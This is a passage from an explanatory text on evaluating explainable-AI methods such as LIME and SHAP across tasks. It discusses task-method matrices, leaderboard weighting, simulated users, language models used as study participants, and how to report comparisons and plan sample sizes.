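To predict whether LIME will still outperform another method in a new setting, an engineer needs to know how large LIME's lead was and how much such leads usually vary between settings. If the lead was 20 points, LIME would stay ahead even after losing 15, but a two-point lead would disappear if the new setting suited the other method slightly better. A single experiment measures only the size of the lead.

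### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting results from many settings in a matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry is the method's performance on the task. One entry might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helps American doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

The following small matrix is invented. The entries are the percentage of people who succeed at each task.

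| Task | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: applicants find a change that would get them approved | 80 | 60 | 71 |
| Faults: engineers find an error in the model | 60 | 80 | 71 |

Suppose researchers try A and B on a new task, in which loan officers look for applicants the model has misjudged. A scores 74 and B scores 66. We would expect these scores if the new task were 70% like the advice task and 30% like the fault task, since 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74 and 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66. With the same mixture, we would expect C, which nobody has tested on the new task, to score 71, so A is still the best guess for loan officers.

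Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to make this kind of inference on a large scale, much as a film service predicts what someone will like from other people's ratings. The usual technique, matrix factorisation, approximates each entry as

*P*(*m*, *t*) ≈ Σ *u*(*t*, *f*) · *v*(*m*, *f*),

where *u* is how much task *t* depends on a hidden factor *f*, *v* is how much method *m* offers of that factor, and the sum runs over a few factors. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the known entries and uses them to predict the missing ones.

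The factors come out as unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to guess what they represent and test the guesses. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested four for tasks:

- Global or local question: someone looking for bias needs to know about general patterns, while someone justifying a refusal needs the reasons for one decision.
- Time: preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts online may need similar explanations, because both involve a quick decision about one case. A scientist studying a large biological dataset may have days.
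- Expertise: a clinician who already groups autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions can take in more at once. Experts may also prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know.
- Incompleteness: the gap in the problem might concern the inputs, the costs or the model's internal structure.

They suggested similar factors for methods, such as whether an explanation consists of raw features, broader concepts or past cases, how many of these it contains, and how it organises them. Simple experiments with laypeople could vary one factor at a time.

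Nobody appears to have built the matrix on a scale that would reveal such factors. The experiments by Colin and colleagues cover six methods in three settings, but the end-task is the same in all three. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanations of language-processing models, scores methods on properties instead of tasks. In its example, Integrated Gradients did best on complexity and SHAP on agreement with human reasoning. Users still have to decide which property matters for their purpose, which the matrix was supposed to show.

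One obstacle is that few researchers run the necessary experiments. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of papers said explanations serve users, but most had not tested this with users. Another is that each row has to cover a narrow task. "Debugging" covers problems as different as missing data and reliance on an irrelevant background, so a single score for it would be hard to interpret.

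### Averages

Leaderboards often average each method's scores across tasks. In the invented table, an equally weighted average puts C first with 71, ahead of A and B with 70 each, although C isn't the best method for either task. But if the advice task counts for 60% and the fault task for 40%, A comes first with 72, followed by C with 71 and B with 68. If the advice task has weight *w*, A scores 60 + 20*w*, B scores 80 − 20*w* and C scores 71, so C leads only when *w* is between 0.45 and 0.55.

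Equal weighting therefore assumes that the tasks matter almost equally. Choosing which tasks to include has the same effect as weighting them. If the leaderboard's owners added a third task with the same scores as the advice task, A would lead with 73.3.

When we average the scores, we also assume that a point on one task is worth a point on the other. Suppose the fault task is a yes-or-no question, so guessing scores 50. If we rescale it so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100, A, B and C score 20, 60 and 42 on it. Their averages across the two tasks become 50, 60 and 56.5, which puts B first.

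The average matters mainly to someone who has to use one method for everything. A bank that can give A to applicants and B to engineers scores 80 on both tasks, nine points better than C. C is a sensible choice for someone who has to commit before knowing which task will come up, or who can't accept a score as low as 60.

If each entry came from 100 different people, C's one-point lead in the average would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 20-point gaps between A and B would have standard errors of about 6 points. Publishing only the average would show C's lead and omit these more reliable gaps.

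If one method is at least as good as another on every task, it ranks at least as high however the tasks are weighted. Blackwell's theorem identifies the pairs of explanations for which this is guaranteed for ideal readers. For other pairs, a leaderboard is more useful if it shows every entry and lets readers choose their own weights.

### Asking people which properties matter

Each entry in the matrix requires an experiment, so researchers have looked for substitutes that take less work. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with experience of financial investment. Participants rated the importance of twelve properties of an explanation on a five-point scale for each of several purposes. The table gives some of the combined averages. Completeness here means the extent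 to which the explanation covers what the model uses.

| Property | Judging what a model can do | Making a decision | Learning about a subject | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Stability | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.28 |

Completeness mattered much more for auditing than for making a decision, while ease of understanding mattered less. Participants consistently wanted explanations to convey the model's uncertainty and the explanation's own limits, which few existing methods do. The experts' ratings differed significantly by purpose but not by application (loans, hiring, investment, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending). Each application had only about seven experts, so this is weak evidence that the findings transfer between fields.

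Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. Someone would score a method on each property, multiply each score by the property's importance rating for their purpose, and add up the results. This would fill in a whole row without an experiment, but a sum allows minor strengths to outweigh a serious fault. For auditing, the combined ratings were 2.84 for compactness and 2.73 for novelty, which together exceed the 4.66 for faithfulness. If we score each property 0 or 1, an unfaithful explanation that is compact and novel scores higher than a faithful one that is neither, other things being equal. Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness would avoid this.

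A harder problem to fix is that the weights are opinions. Participants imagined needing an explanation but did not use one, and Liao and colleagues warn that ratings may not reflect behaviour. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, also find little evidence of how such properties relate to how well an explanation suits real situations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions between people and AI, and found that standard metrics poorly predicted how clear people found explanations or how confident they were in their decisions.

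Using language models to rate explanations is cheaper but doesn't solve this problem. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), methods that explain single predictions averaged 4.20 for suitability to the task, while methods that describe the whole model averaged 3.61 but rated higher for faithfulness. The pattern is plausible, but nobody tested it by performing the tasks with these explanations.

### Simulated users

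Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced people with a program that has to perform the task. Their procedure has three steps.

1. The researchers choose a question with a known answer, such as whether a model's training data contains a certain fault. They then generate many examples, each consisting of exactly what a participant would see and the correct answer.
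2. They train a neural network, the simulated user, to give the answer from what it sees. They train a separate one for each explanation method, and another without explanations.
3. They test each simulated user on new examples. High accuracy means that the explanation contains information about the answer in a form that the network can learn to use.

The accuracy is a rough estimate of the score Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner would get from the same display, although the network has to learn from a limited number of examples.

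The researchers compared simulated users with crowd workers on two tasks. In the slope task, people saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, usually with an importance score for each measurement, and judged whether a longer piece would cost more. Each question used a different model, so memorising one model's behaviour didn't help. In the missing-data task, people saw plots that combined the explanations of 1,000 cases, and judged whether someone had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age before training a model to predict income.

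Twenty people per method answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals for people. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature, so its curves serve as its explanation.

| Explanation | Slope task, simulated | Slope task, people | Missing data, simulated | Missing data, people |
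|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

LIME beat SHAP by 28 points on the slope task (*p* = 0.002), but SHAP beat LIME by 19 points on the missing-data task (*p* = 0.04). These results are better evidence for the middle claim than the rank changes in the earlier experiments with people, because they measure performance and both differences are statistically significant. LIME's advantage on the slope task makes sense, because a SHAP value can have the opposite sign to the slope.

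On both tasks, the simulated users correctly identified which explanations would help people. They did not predict how well people would do, since people with LIME scored 30 points lower than the simulated user on the slope task. They also failed to predict small differences. On the same task, the simulated users did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's averages were in the reverse order, though none of the differences between them was significant. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

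Researchers can also use a simulated user to reject an unpromising method with little effort. In another trial, a simulated user looked for wrongly labelled photographs of dogs. It was right more than 95% of the time when given the model's prediction, but only 50% to 65% of the time when given maps of important pixels. In an earlier experiment, people looking for the same fault had also relied on the prediction rather than the maps.

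A neural network used as a simulated user doesn't get tired or misread instructions, and it may benefit from extra detail that would overwhelm a person. It also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful. If a method encoded the correct answer in the last digit of an importance score, the simulated user could learn the code and score 100%, but people would probably never notice the code.

### Language models as participants

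A language model can read a study's instructions and answer as a participant would, without task-specific training. *ConSim* (2025) tests concept-based explanations this way, by asking language models to predict another model's output. It presents the results as an approximation that could justify a later study with people.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 language models on versions of five published human studies, each with a different purpose. They compare a language model to a badly calibrated thermometer, which still puts temperatures in the right order if it reads ten degrees too high everywhere. A language model's ranking of two explanations is certain to match the human ranking if its errors for the two differ by less than the gap between the human averages. The same condition applies to moving a result between settings, with the language model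 as the new setting.

In one of the five studies, 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three displays to improve a model's training data. The display that combined facts about the data with facts about the model worked best, followed by facts about the data alone, then facts about the model alone. The rankings from 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with this order, but only five of the correlations had a 95% interval entirely above zero. This is weak agreement, because half of the possible rankings of three items correlate positively with any given one. For a different purpose, GPT-5 rated how likely viewers were to watch a recommendation, and its average ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's across six kinds of explanation. Language models may be better at imitating what people say they would do than what they achieve after several attempts.

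The five studies don't form a matrix like the one Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, because each study compared a different set of explanations. Kenny and colleagues could therefore check whether a language model reproduces the ranking for one purpose, but not whether a method that is good for one purpose is also good for another.

Studies on other subjects also give reason for caution about using simulated people in place of real ones. Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate 30 people's writing and judgements in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of AI agents.

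### What a comparison should report

A reader can judge whether a result might apply to her own setting only if the researchers describe theirs. The table shows what they need to report, using the slope task as an example.

| What to report | In the slope task |
|---|---|
| User | Crowd workers in the United States and Canada, after 15 practice questions with feedback |
| Information already available | The item's height, length and predicted price |
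| Task | Judge whether a longer item would cost more |
| Metric | Percentage correct on 15 test questions |
| Comparison method | The same display without importance scores |
| Uncertainty | 20 people per method, with 95% confidence intervals |

Doshi-Velez and Kim would also specify which part of the problem is incomplete and what the explanation is made of. Small details, such as the wording of instructions, can matter too. In an early trial of the slope task, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Many took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, so the researchers shortened the instructions so that people would learn from the feedback instead.

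Who can use a result depends on the method it is compared against. Anyone with access to the furniture model could query it directly and be right every time, so LIME's 69% matters only to people without access.

The most helpful way to report uncertainty is to give an interval for the difference between two methods. Based on the figures for the slope task, LIME's lead over SHAP has a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 42 points. A reader can then ask whether her own setting is likely to change the lead by more than 14 points.

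### Which changes threaten a ranking most

The best-supported threat to comparing methods across settings is a change in the question people ask about the model. LIME was 28 points ahead of SHAP on the slope task but 19 points behind on the missing-data task. The two tasks also differed in their data and display, but the mathematics of the two methods gives a reason to expect SHAP to do badly on questions about slopes.

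Changing the metric can also reverse a result. In one case, seeing a model's weights helped people predict the model but made them worse at correcting it. Results also depend on the information people already have, since an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation she could have worked out herself.

The severity of a fault may also matter, though the evidence is weaker and comes only from simulated users. When the missing-data fault affected 5% of high earners, the simulated user was right 81% of the time with SHAP and 59% with GAM. At 20%, it was always right with both. Results also differed between the two methods for another fault, in which two features carry the same information, although GAM's results varied widely between runs. So methods can rank differently on two tasks even when both involve looking for data errors.

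Expertise and time pressure may well change which method is best, but none of the experiments described here isolated either effect. Changing only the subject matter seems less likely to change the best method, judging by the benchmark of language models with hidden rules, but the unstable scores for feature labels are a reason to check.

Checking a ranking takes more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two methods, a study needs about

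*n* = 7.84 · (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *d*²

people per method, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of people's scores with each method. On the slope task these were 28 points for LIME and 14 for SHAP. Twenty people per method are then enough to detect a difference of 20 points, but a difference of 10 points would take about 78. A matrix of ten tasks and ten methods would need 7,800 participants at that rate. Chen and colleagues paid $2.50 each, so crowd workers would cost less than $20,000. It would cost far more to recruit doctors and engineers for the real tasks.

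The engineer at the bank can choose a method before the whole matrix is filled in. Her question about missing account histories is much closer to the missing-data task than to the slope task, so SHAP is a better first choice than LIME, despite the experiment she read. The match isn't exact, because her branch recorded zeros instead of averages and she knows more about models than a crowd worker. Before using either method, she should plot the recorded account histories for each branch. A large spike at zero in one branch's plot might answer her question without any explanation of the model.
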